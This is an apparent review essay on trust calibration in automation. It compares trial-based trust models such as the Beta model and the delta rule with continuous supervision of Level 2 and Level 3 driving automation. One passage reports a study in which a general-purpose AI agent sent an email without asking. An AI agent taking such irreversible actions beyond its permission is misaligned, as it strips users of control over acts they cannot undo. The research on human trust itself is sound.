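# Trust Calibration Under Continuous Monitoring and in Discrete Trials

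## Trust, reliance and two kinds of supervision

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. It is a concept in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It matters because people leave automation in charge when it is about to fail, and reject automation that would have done better than they did. Researchers have studied the problem in two kinds of task, continuous monitoring and discrete trials.

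In one kind of supervision, a person makes a series of separate judgements with the help of an automated aid. Suppose she checks X-ray images of luggage. The aid marks an image as clear or suspicious, she accepts or rejects the mark, the screen shows whether the aid was right, and the next image appears. She does this forty times. Each image is a discrete trial, a bounded episode in which the automation succeeds or fails once.

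The other task is continuous supervision. For example, a driver on a motorway switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which steers it along the middle of its lane. Both run without a break for an hour while he watches, and he must step in whenever they go wrong. They may go wrong once in that hour or not at all in a year of commuting, and when they do, he may have a second or two to act.

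The luggage task produces forty outcomes, forty choices and, if the experimenter asks for them, forty ratings of trust. Most quantitative models of trust in automation are based on data of this kind. These models may not describe drivers, but anyone who uses one to predict how closely drivers will watch their cars, or how they will treat a car after its first serious error, assumes that they do.

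### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust in automation comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, found that a quarter of the core articles in their dataset cite the review.

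Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these meanings with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, such as following the system's advice, leaving it switched on, or watching it less. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may trust it and still steer by hand because he trusts himself more. So a person's behaviour alone doesn't show how much they trust a system, and a model that predicts trust ratings may still get reliance wrong.

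Calibration is how closely trust matches a system's capability. In overtrust, trust exceeds what the system can do, which is likely to lead to misuse. In distrust, also called undertrust, trust falls short of what the system can do, and people neglect a system that would have helped them. Researchers often apply the same test to reliance, asking whether people use the system when use is warranted and overrule it when it isn't.

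A single level of trust is too crude a target for calibration, though, because a system's capability changes from one moment to the next. Lee and See therefore added temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows these changes rather than reflecting only the long-run average. Suppose lane centring works nearly perfectly on dry, well-marked roads and poorly where the paint has worn away. A driver whose trust matches the yearly average is well calibrated overall but badly overtrusts the system on the worn stretch, where calibration matters most. The luggage screener may not have this problem. If her aid errs at random on one image in five, she cannot tell from a given image whether the aid is wrong, so she can learn only its average reliability.

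Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, so it falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after a repair. The equations for this come from studies that track trust from trial to trial. In their account, poor temporal specificity acts like a delay in a control system. The person keeps reacting to how the automation used to perform, so their reliance fluctuates.

### The loop between trust and reliance

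Trust affects reliance, and reliance affects trust because it determines how much of the system's behavior a person sees. Lee and See treat the two as a closed loop. Someone who distrusts a system leaves it off, sees little of what it can do, and has little reason to change their mind. Someone who trusts it uses it, sees it work, and trusts it more. They may also check it less often, so their trust can keep growing even though the system makes occasional errors.

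The loop reinforces both high and low trust. Lee and See suggest that two operators whose initial trust differs only slightly may therefore end up with one using full automation and the other full manual control. They offer this partly to explain why people in the same experiment differ so much.

How much an operator's reliance affects what she learns about automation depends on the kind of automation. An aid that supplies information remains visible to someone who ignores it. A luggage screener who rejects the aid's mark still sees the mark, and the screen still shows her whether it was right, so she gets the same evidence whatever she decides. But operators cannot observe the performance of automation that acts, such as the automatic pump controller that Lee and See describe, while they do the task by hand. Lee and See think this may be one reason why trust does not fully recover after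 such a controller improves.

A driver's reliance on the system limits what he can learn about it. He learns nothing while it is off, and if he looks away while it is on, he learns only what he can feel through the seat and the steering wheel. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) uses an on-road study as its worked example, and the results suggest how this affects drivers. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the section on it in the owner's manual, then drove a car with it ten times over two months on a fixed route. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth, and never fell substantially. Limitations they did not meet on the road disappeared from their mental model of the system, although the manual had described them. Fifteen drivers on one route is thin evidence, and the route restricted what they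 could meet, but most commuters face a similar restriction because they also drive the same road every day.

### The driver's job at Levels 2 and 3

What a driver should do with automation depends on its class. The usual classification comes from SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. The edition in general use, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), defines six levels from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). It divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events.

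At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed together, but has only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events. The driver does the rest and supervises throughout. The plain-language chart in SAE (2021) reads, "You must constantly supervise these support features". The driver using cruise control and lane centring together is at Level 2.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver need not watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system asks, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after that. The blog Safe Autonomy (2021) calls it a common misconception that a Level 3 driver should notice objects the system has missed; that is the system's job unless it has a fault. The mistake also appears in research. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation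 of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, write that at Level 3 "the driver monitors the system". The instructions in their simulator experiment were closer to the standard. They told one group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their attention on the road, and told the other that the simulation would handle everything but that they should be ready to take over on request.

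The simulator behaved identically for both groups, and only the instructions differed. This fairly reflects how the levels work, since they define roles, not conduct. According to ISO and SAE, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Calling a car Level 2 therefore establishes who is responsible, but not whether anyone is watching. Walker and colleagues accordingly expect overtrust to do the most serious harm at the lower levels, where safety depends on the person. At Levels 4 and 5, which need no human fallback, they see underuse as the main risk, and a less serious one.

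The standard also defines failure more narrowly than a driver would. ISO and SAE use "system failure" to mean a malfunction, which excludes a temporary lapse caused by the design limits of a Level 2 feature. If lane centring loses a faded line and lets the car drift towards a barrier, there may have been no system failure under the standard. The driver would call it a failure, and the driver's sense is the useful one for studying trust.

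SAE (2026) appears to have since reworded the levels. A standards seller lists a new edition, dated September 2026, that renames at least some of them. Research on trust and driving automation so far uses the older wording.

### Five differences

The luggage screener and the driver differ in five ways that bear on whether a model of her trust can describe his.

One difference is whether outcomes can be counted. If a luggage-screening aid is right on 32 of 40 images, its reliability is 80 per cent, and a model can adjust the screener's trust after each image. An hour of lane centring has no such count. An engineer can state failures per hour or per kilometre, but it is unclear whether a success would be a bend, a minute or the whole trip. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations he has met, not by time or distance,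 but they acknowledge that nobody agrees on when a situation begins or ends from the driver's point of view. Defining a situation is easier for the machine, because its sensor range and update rate provide a natural unit. A modeller who wants to apply a trial-based model to the driver has to choose a unit, and an hour-long trip without a failure counts as one success if the unit is the trip and 3,600 if it is the second. Level 3 automation is a little closer to the luggage task, because each request to take over is an event that one can count.

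The screener also sees every outcome, because the experimenter puts it on the screen. The driver sees an outcome only if he is looking when it happens. Correct steering doesn't draw his attention, and he misses a small wobble that corrects itself while he glances at his phone. Lee and See, following Meyer, distinguish automation that explicitly signals when to act, such as a hazard warning, from automation that indicates normal operation, where the signal to act is that the indication stops. Supervising a Level 2 car is mostly of the second kind, and a driver can easily fail to notice that an indication has stopped. Walker and colleagues add that other activities during the drive hinder calibration because they keep drivers from observing the system.

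What counts as reliance depends on the task. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. They separate cooperative tasks, in which the person follows or rejects a prompt from the system, from delegation tasks, in which the system operates largely on its own. Most of the delegation tasks involve vehicles. Reliance on advice from AI is easy to score. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers commonly count how often users agree with the system's predictions and follow them. Accepting a wrong answer is then overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A screener who accepts all forty marks from an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time overrelies eight times, once for each wrong mark.

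The driver has no recommendation to agree with, so there is no comparable measure of his reliance. He can leave the system on or turn it off, but two drivers who leave it on for the whole hour have the same record by that measure, even if one watched the road and the other read his messages. Lee and See conceded that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification and that it is often a matter of degree. For a supervising driver, it varies mostly in how much attention he pays. Benk and Sokol say that accepting or rejecting a single output follows the classical model of supervisory control. That seems to overlook monitoring, which is nearly all that a supervisor of continuous automation does.

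Measures used in place of agreement also have problems. Petkac and colleagues scored the hand positions of 25 drivers at five moments around a collision alert, using a five-point scale from resting off the wheel to gripping the top of it. They took higher hand positions to mean lower trust. By this measure, the Level 2 group trusted the system less than the Level 3 group did. But the experimenters had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, so their hand positions may reflect obedience as much as trust.

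The two kinds of supervision also differ in how much time a person has to respond to a failure. When the aid marks a suspicious bag as clear, the screener can look at the image again before she answers. At Level 3, the standard gives the driver at least several seconds after a request to take over, but at Level 2 it guarantees no time. ISO and SAE describe a steering feature that loses a camera, displays a message and disengages at the same moment, so that the driver must resume steering immediately. A lapse at a design limit may come with no message, in which case the available time starts to run before the driver notices anything. Trust therefore does its harm at different times. It affects the screener while she is deciding, with the aid's answer in front of her. It affects the driver earlier, when he lets his eyes wander, and he cannot make up for that lost attention once the car begins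 to drift.

Finally, the two settings differ in whether a person can learn from a failure before it does harm. If the screener accepts a wrong mark on the twelfth image, she finds out at once, perhaps loses a point, and is warier on the thirteenth. A driver can learn this way only from a failure that he or someone else catches, or that happens to be mild. Walker and colleagues want researchers to treat recovery from malfunctions, such as retaking control after a sensor fails, as part of calibration. They are probably right, but the drivers best placed to recover are those who were watching, and they had the least overtrust to correct. A driver who had stopped watching may get his first clear evidence of the system's limits from a crash.

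Trial experiments have trouble showing how much this matters, because the failures in them seldom hurt anyone. Every study in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues took place online or in a laboratory. Lee and See concluded from the older literature that no single level of reliability leads to distrust, and that the effect of a failure depends on its timing, its consequences and what the person expected. An experiment with forty luggage images can vary the timing and perhaps the expectation, but the consequences stay small. A model built on its data therefore has little basis for predicting how a serious failure would affect the driver's trust.

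## How trust changes from trial to trial

A person's trust in a machine drops when the machine fails and recovers slowly afterwards. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to write equations that calculate a person's current trust from their previous trust and what the machine has just done. Most of these equations use a sequence of separate outcomes, like the luggage screener's forty images. The experiment that started the work, however, simulated a machine that runs continuously.

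### A continuous plant, cut into trials

Lee and Moray published that experiment in 1992. Their participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed ten training trials and fifty experimental ones over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

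From the ratings Lee and Moray built a time-series model, in which trust on one trial depends on trust on the trial before, on the plant's output, and on whether a fault occurred. In outline:

trust now = φ × (trust before) + a × (plant output) − b × (1 if a fault occurred, otherwise 0)

The inertia comes from φ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of a change in trust that carries over to the next trial. For illustration, suppose φ is 0.6 and a fault lowers the rating by two points. The rating is still 1.2 points lower on the next trial, then 0.7, then 0.4. The operator's trust recovers from a single fault in a handful of trials, but it is still low if a second fault comes soon after the first.

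A real pasteurisation plant runs continuously. The pumps and heater keep adjusting as liquid flows through, and the operator watches and steps in when she thinks she must, so her job is closer to the driver's than to the luggage screener's. Lee and Moray divided the operation into trials, which gave them regular ratings and a fault variable that could be 1 or 0. Their equation includes the fact that a fault occurred on trial 26, but not when the operator noticed it or whether she was watching the pump at the time. The rating at the end of each trial also made her look back over how the plant had just performed, which drivers are not asked to do.

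Four years later Muir and Moray reported two more experiments with a simulated process-control task. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the whole system's performance. Lee and Moray's equation allows for this because output and faults are separate terms, so a fault can lower trust while output holds steady. The finding matters for driving, where most lapses are harmless. A driver who sees the car wobble within its lane and correct itself will probably trust lane centring a little less, even though the wobble was harmless.

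Muir and Moray also found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component but not to separate components. A driver who notices a lane-centring error may therefore be more likely to doubt the cruise control if he thinks of the two as one system. Models that describe trust with a single number cannot represent this difference.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, based an equation on three patterns in the earlier experiments. Trust at any moment depends on trust just before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine. A linear rule like Lee and Moray's does not capture the third pattern, because a fault has the same direct effect on the fiftieth trial as on the first. It can also predict trust values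 outside the scale.

Guo and Yang instead treat trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of α as the evidence a person holds in the machine's favour and β as the evidence against it. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

When the machine succeeds, α grows by a fixed amount, ws, and β stays the same. When it fails, β grows by another fixed amount, wf, and α stays the same. The model therefore describes each person with four numbers: ws, wf, and her starting values of α and β, which stand for her attitude before she has seen the machine work.

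Guo and Yang draw one of their figures with ws = 20 and wf = 50, which are example values, not estimates for real people. If α = 200 and β = 50, trust is 200/250, or 0.80. One failure raises β to 100, and trust falls to 200/300, about 0.67. Each success then adds 20 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so trust is 300/400, or 0.75, after five successes and 400/500, or 0.80, after ten. Trust therefore takes ten successes to recover from one failure, although a failure has only two and a half times the weight of a success.

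A failure lowers trust less as evidence accumulates. With α = 2,000 and β = 500, trust is again 0.80, but one failure lowers it only to 0.78.

If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, the starting values eventually stop mattering and trust settles at

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

With the weights above and a reliability of 90%, trust settles at 18/23, or 0.78. At 80% it settles at 0.62, and at 70% it settles at 0.48. It settles at r only if the two weights are equal. If a rating of 0.78 means the same as a reliability of 78%, a person who gives failures more weight than successes will therefore undertrust an imperfect machine however long she uses it. But the two may well not mean the same, since the rating scale usually runs from no trust to complete trust, and participants choose what the middle means.

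To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from an earlier experiment with 39 people. Each person controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' threat alerts were right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one. Guo and Yang left out one person at a time and estimated typical values of the four numbers from the other 38. They then adjusted these values for the person left out, using that person's ratings on the first ten trials and on every tenth trial after that.

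The Beta model's typical prediction error (the root mean square error) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for a probabilistic model called Optimo. The Beta model deserves some credit for its lower error, but the comparison was not quite fair to Optimo, which normally also learns from what the person does, such as taking over from the robot. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' record of successes and failures. The Beta model's accuracy also depended partly on how often people rated their trust. Its error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25th trial. Drivers don't normally rate their trust in lane centring, so an error of 0.072 is weak evidence of how well the model would predict theirs.

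Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" swing up and down, and "disbelievers" report low trust throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust. Guo and Yang based the sorting on the model's prediction error for each person and the person's average trust on a logarithmic scale. An oscillator is therefore partly someone whose trust the model predicts badly, and the label doesn't explain why.

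### The delta rule

The Beta model is blind to order. Ten successes and two failures leave a person with the same trust whether the failures came at the start or five minutes ago. The delta rule, an older idea from research on learning, gives recent outcomes more influence. After each outcome, the person moves her estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

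The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.80, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.72 and a success raises it to 0.82. After the failure, it takes four successes to bring the estimate back to at least 0.80. Each outcome loses influence at a steady rate as new ones arrive, so the estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes that gives the latest the most weight. In the long run, it fluctuates around the machine's true reliability but never settles as trust in the Beta model does, because the learning rate stays constant.

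Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared the delta rule with seven alternatives. They reanalysed data from 240 students in eight conditions, drawn from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the student saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability usually changed during the session without warning. In one condition, it was 90% for the first 40 ships, 30% for the next 40 and 90% again for the last 80.

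One alternative was a static Bayesian model, similar to Guo and Yang's, that counts successes and failures equally. In three others, people recall particular past outcomes, such as the latest one or the one that followed the aid's last similar run of results. In another, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then change it all at once. A baseline model had no learning.

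The last alternative was the two-kernel delta rule, in which a person keeps two running estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. She normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the machine has changed, she reports the fast one until they converge again.

The two-kernel rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, on a measure that penalises models for extra parameters. In the remaining condition, one unusual participant determined which model fitted best. The plain delta rule also generally fitted well. The static Bayesian model fitted badly because people's judgements moved with the latest outcome much more than a model that ignores the order of outcomes allows. The two-kernel rule also fitted best in the condition where the aid stayed 75% reliable throughout, so people were not just reacting to changes in reliability.

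Yet no single rule described most people, so the rule that best fits a group may predict a particular driver poorly. For 83% of participants, there was a clear best-fitting model. Among them, the two-kernel rule fit best for at most 48% in any condition, and the model without learning fit best for 7 to 47%, depending on the condition. Some of the students best described by the model without learning may not have been trying.

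The Beta model and the two-kernel rule differ most in what they predict after a failure that follows a long faultless run, which is the failure that matters most for a driver. In the Beta model with the numbers used above, a person's trust is 0.99 after 200 successes in a row, and one failure lowers it to 0.98. The two-kernel rule predicts a larger but brief drop. With the average values for one of the conditions (learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31), both estimates are close to 1 after the same 200 successes. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.97 and the fast one to 0.65. The gap of 0.32 just exceeds the threshold, so the person reports 0.65. One more success narrows the gap to 0.20, and the person reports 0.97 again.

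Neither prediction is reliable. People varied widely around the averages, and a slightly higher threshold would remove the drop. No participant in these experiments judged the aid more than 160 times, so none saw a faultless run of 200. Still, although both models describe short experiments reasonably well, their predictions for this failure differ by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

### Whose mistake, and what it cost

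In the equations so far, the only new information after a trial is whether the machine was right. Yang and colleagues tested whether people also consider their own performance and how the trial ended. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 trials of a memory test. On each trial they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The table gives the average change in trust for each combination of events, except two that hardly ever occurred.

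| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when it led a person to abandon a right answer (−5.0) than when she ignored it and stayed right (−3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same error both times. A right recommendation raised trust more when she had been wrong on her own (+1.9) than when she had been right (+1.2). A wrong one seemed to lower trust more when she had been right on her own (−5.0) than when she had been wrong (−4.2), but that difference was only marginally significant.

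Because of outcome bias, the driver loses less trust in the car after a failure he catches in time than after one that ends in a crash. This hurts calibration, because a car that drifts is equally unreliable whether he corrects it or it hits the barrier. The result does not contradict Muir and Moray's, since a harmless error still lowered trust in the aid by 3.7 points.

In the table, failures moved trust about three times as much as successes, and Yang and colleagues conclude that failures have the larger effect. Much of the gap, though, comes from where trust stands on the scale. Average trust was about 70 at the end of the experiment, which leaves 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. From there, a delta rule with one learning rate for all outcomes would already produce falls more than twice as large as rises. As a share of the points available to gain or lose, the successes moved trust by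 about 4 to 6% and the failures by about 5 to 7%, so failures carry some extra weight, but far less than three times as much.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a physical robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed a delivery task it had just completed successfully. That 19.5-point fall is about a quarter of the trust people had before the failure, and one such fall makes it hard to tell whether they gave the failure special weight.

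Better evidence that failures weigh more comes from models that separate a rating's position on the scale from the weight of the outcome. Guo and Yang found that the weight of failures (wf) was larger than the weight of successes (ws) for most of their participants. In the memory experiment, the final ratings were 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70, 80 and 90% reliable. All three are below the aid's reliability, as expected if failures weigh more, but above the long-run values of 48, 62 and 78 that weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures would produce.

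### Machines that get better or worse

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, but software updates and the weather change what a car can do. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with an automated recommendation. The recommendations declined from 100% to 50% reliable for one group and improved from 50% to 100% for another. Trust fell in the declining group, as expected, but it also fell in the improving group. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100% and trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust has difficulty recovering once a person has used an unreliable system, and they advise against giving people automation before it is reliable enough.

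This result is hard to explain with the delta rule. If reliability changes evenly over the 300 trials, a person with a learning rate of 0.03 should end with an estimate of about 0.95 for the improving aid and 0.55 for the declining one. The Beta model, which ignores the order of trials, does better. Both groups see about 225 successes and 75 failures, so with the weights and starting values used earlier, the model gives both a final estimate of 0.55, well below the initial 0.80. Rittenberg and colleagues' improving group therefore seem to have kept counting early failures against the machine, while Strickland and colleagues' students seem to have quickly forgotten them.

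The difference may come from the question people were asked. Strickland and colleagues modelled answers about whether the aid would get the next ship right, which a person can judge from the last few ships. Trust is broader, because somebody may accept that an aid has been right lately and still not want to depend on it. If so, the models that best describe judgements of reliability may predict that trust recovers faster than it does. Drivers' early experience would then matter more than those models imply, and a driver whose first weeks with lane centring went badly might still avoid it after an update had fixed the problem.

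### What the equations take for granted

These models all take a list of ones and zeros as input. A researcher who uses one assumes that outcomes can be counted, that the person learns each outcome before the next trial, and that all failures are equally bad. Guo and Yang acknowledge most of these assumptions, noting that their model requires each outcome to be either a success or a failure and to be available immediately after the task.

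Feedback helps people learn from trial to trial whether to trust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that, in two of the conditions, argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. After four such conversations, the researchers measured how often the assistant won the person over in a fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so participants, much like a driver who has looked away from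 the road, had little chance of spotting errors themselves.

Some recent models relax the assumption about feedback. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) modelled the trust of 53 people who searched images for soldiers with AI advice. Participants received feedback only the day after each of five sessions, and some received only a ranking. They rated their trust every ten images, and the best model, a decision tree, explained about 70% of the variation in the ratings. The model relied mostly on information about the individual. The figure dropped to 52% without each participant's initial trust and to 61% without the variable that identified the participant, while removing any one of the feedback variables changed it by about two points at most. The model is therefore of little use for predicting the trust of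 a driver who has not been studied.

Feedback can also be missing because the person never used the machine. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people chose for each delivery whether to send a robot out on its own or control it by hand, while doing a second task. The model treats trust as a hidden state that influences this choice, so it includes the loop between trust and reliance. The deliveries are still separate episodes, though, and each has a clear result.

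Researchers have also begun to question whether all failures affect trust equally. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) made the stakes an input to their model. They asked 245 people to guess from short profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 profiles. Some participants lost 5 points for a wrong answer and others lost 20. The model infers trust from whether people accept the advice, and by its estimates, trust was more stable when the stakes were higher. But the 20-point penalty was worth only five cents, and each participant's penalty was the same for every mistake. The model can therefore represent a more serious task, but not one in which a single failure is far worse than the others.

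Whether a person can undo a mistake may affect trust more than the stakes do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent for several tasks. They trusted it significantly less when it sent an email without asking than when it picked out a file in a task with higher stakes. The students could check the file before acting on it, but they could not unsend the email. The sample is small and the study did not involve driving, but a critical failure on the road is even harder to undo. None of the models above includes a term for whether a mistake can be undone.

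Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, have gone furthest in letting individual outcomes differ in weight, but they weight outcomes by how surprising they are, not by how much harm they do. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a visual question and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether it was. After each outcome, their version of the delta rule adjusts a person's baseline trust in the AI and how much its stated confidence affects her judgement, each with separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. An error when the AI claimed 90% confidence greatly changes how she interprets its confidence, while an error at 50% does not change that interpretation. In the conditions where the AI merely overstated or understated its confidence, participants' accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials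 to 87–88% in the last ten.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people thought less of a system's accuracy after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. If drivers react similarly, they would lose more trust in lane centring when it lost track of a freshly painted line than when it lost track of a worn one. This would be good calibration, since failure on an easy stretch is stronger evidence of a poor system.

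The delta rule could account for severity by multiplying the learning rate by a number that grows with the harm. Estimating that number would require data from people who had experienced failures of different severity, and no experiment described here includes a failure that hurt anyone. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed in which a human observer enters a severity for each event, but that severity affects the system's estimate of its own trustworthiness, not the estimate of the user's trust.

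All of these models of people's trust assume that outcomes can be counted, including the ones that delay the feedback or vary the weight of an error. This is the hardest assumption to drop, because the Beta model needs a number of successes to add to α and the delta rule needs a moment at which to update. Lee and Moray got both by dividing their plant's operation into trials. With a car, the modeller has to choose the unit that counts as one outcome, and in the Beta model that choice determines how much trust an uneventful hour adds. Models that take continuous inputs avoid this choice, but they need something else to measure while nothing goes wrong.

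## What can be learned when there are no trials

The Beta model starts from a list of tasks, each of which the machine completes or fails. Guo and Yang give the example of a household robot that reminds an elderly man of a medical check-up. The doctor has moved the appointment, but the robot still has the old date. The man finds out when he arrives at the surgery, and he can then count one failure. Lane centring adjusts the steering continually, so the driver has no comparable point at which to count a success or failure.

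### Cutting an hour into windows

A modeller can turn a drive into tasks by dividing it into windows of equal length and counting each window without a failure as a success. An example is an hour's drive with one failure, using the earlier weights (20 for a success, 50 for a failure) and no starting evidence, so α and β both begin at zero.

| Length of window | Successes | Failures | α | β | Trust |
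|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 5 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| One minute | 59 | 1 | 1,180 | 50 | 0.96 |
| Ten seconds | 359 | 1 | 7,180 | 50 | 0.99 |

The car did the same thing in all three rows, which differ only in the window the modeller chose. Yet trust of 0.67 would suit a driver who is thinking of switching the system off, and trust of 0.99 would suit one who has stopped checking it. Starting evidence narrows the spread, but with α = 200 and β = 50 at the outset, the three results are still 0.75, 0.93 and 0.99.

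In the delta rule, the window length determines how fast trust recovers. The four successes that made up for one failure in the earlier example take 40 minutes with ten-minute windows and 40 seconds with ten-second windows.

One remedy is to make the weight of a success proportional to the length of the window. If ten quiet minutes add 20 to α, then one minute adds 2 and ten seconds add a third. The same hour now gives 0.67, 0.70 and 0.71, so the length of the window hardly matters. But the modeller has to know how much trust a quiet minute adds, and can't estimate that from Guo and Yang's data, because their participants rated their trust after each of 100 drone alerts, so the ratings show only how much each alert changed it.

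In driving studies, the experimenters usually divide the driving into trials. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people 30 videos of takeover situations, with a system that was accurate 95, 80 or 70% of the time. The participants' reported trust quickly came into line with the accuracy. People can evidently adjust their trust in a car when driving is divided into clips, which suggests that this is harder on a real road partly because the driving is continuous.

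Other researchers use events as the unit of analysis. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), trust changes from one incident to the next, depending on the type of incident, whether the car could handle it, and whether the person took over. Trust does not change between incidents. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to data from 51 people. The model samples performance and trust when an event triggers it, because supervisors hear from their machines only intermittently. Whether a quiet hour affects trust in these models therefore depends on what the modeller defines as an event.

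At the other extreme, *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses steps of a tenth of a second to model when a driver intervenes. The simulator recorded data every hundredth of a second, but the researchers thought that interval was too short for a driver to perceive. The limits of a driver's eyesight do not settle how much a tenth of a second without a failure should add to anyone's trust.

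### A failure rate per hour

Safety engineers have to make the same choice. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), they can treat failures as outcomes of discrete trials and estimate a probability per trip or scenario, or treat driving as continuous exposure and estimate a rate per mile or hour.

The discrete option suits a component that acts on demand, such as emergency braking. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with every failure probability equally likely. After some number of demands, the analyst's belief follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the failures plus one and the successes plus one. This is the family of curves that Guo and Yang use for trust, except that every outcome has a weight of 1. Lane centring has no separate demands to count, so the rate is the better fit. If a driver has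 met k failures in T hours, a simple estimate is

failures per hour = (a + k) / (b + T)

Here *a* and *b* stand for what he believed beforehand, as if he had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. The formula is the average of a gamma distribution, which is used for rates as the Beta distribution is used for proportions. Suppose he begins with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, or one failure in ten hours. An hour with one failure would raise his estimate to 2/11, about 0.18 failures an hour. Twenty hours without a failure would instead lower it to 1/30, about 0.03.

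A failure rate does not depend on the modeller's choice of time window. One failure in an hour is the same rate whether someone logs the drive by the minute or by the second. The driver can also use the rate to work out the chance of a trip without a failure, which is about 91% for a half-hour commute at 0.18 failures an hour. That figure also depends on a length of time, but the length comes from the commute rather than from the modeller.

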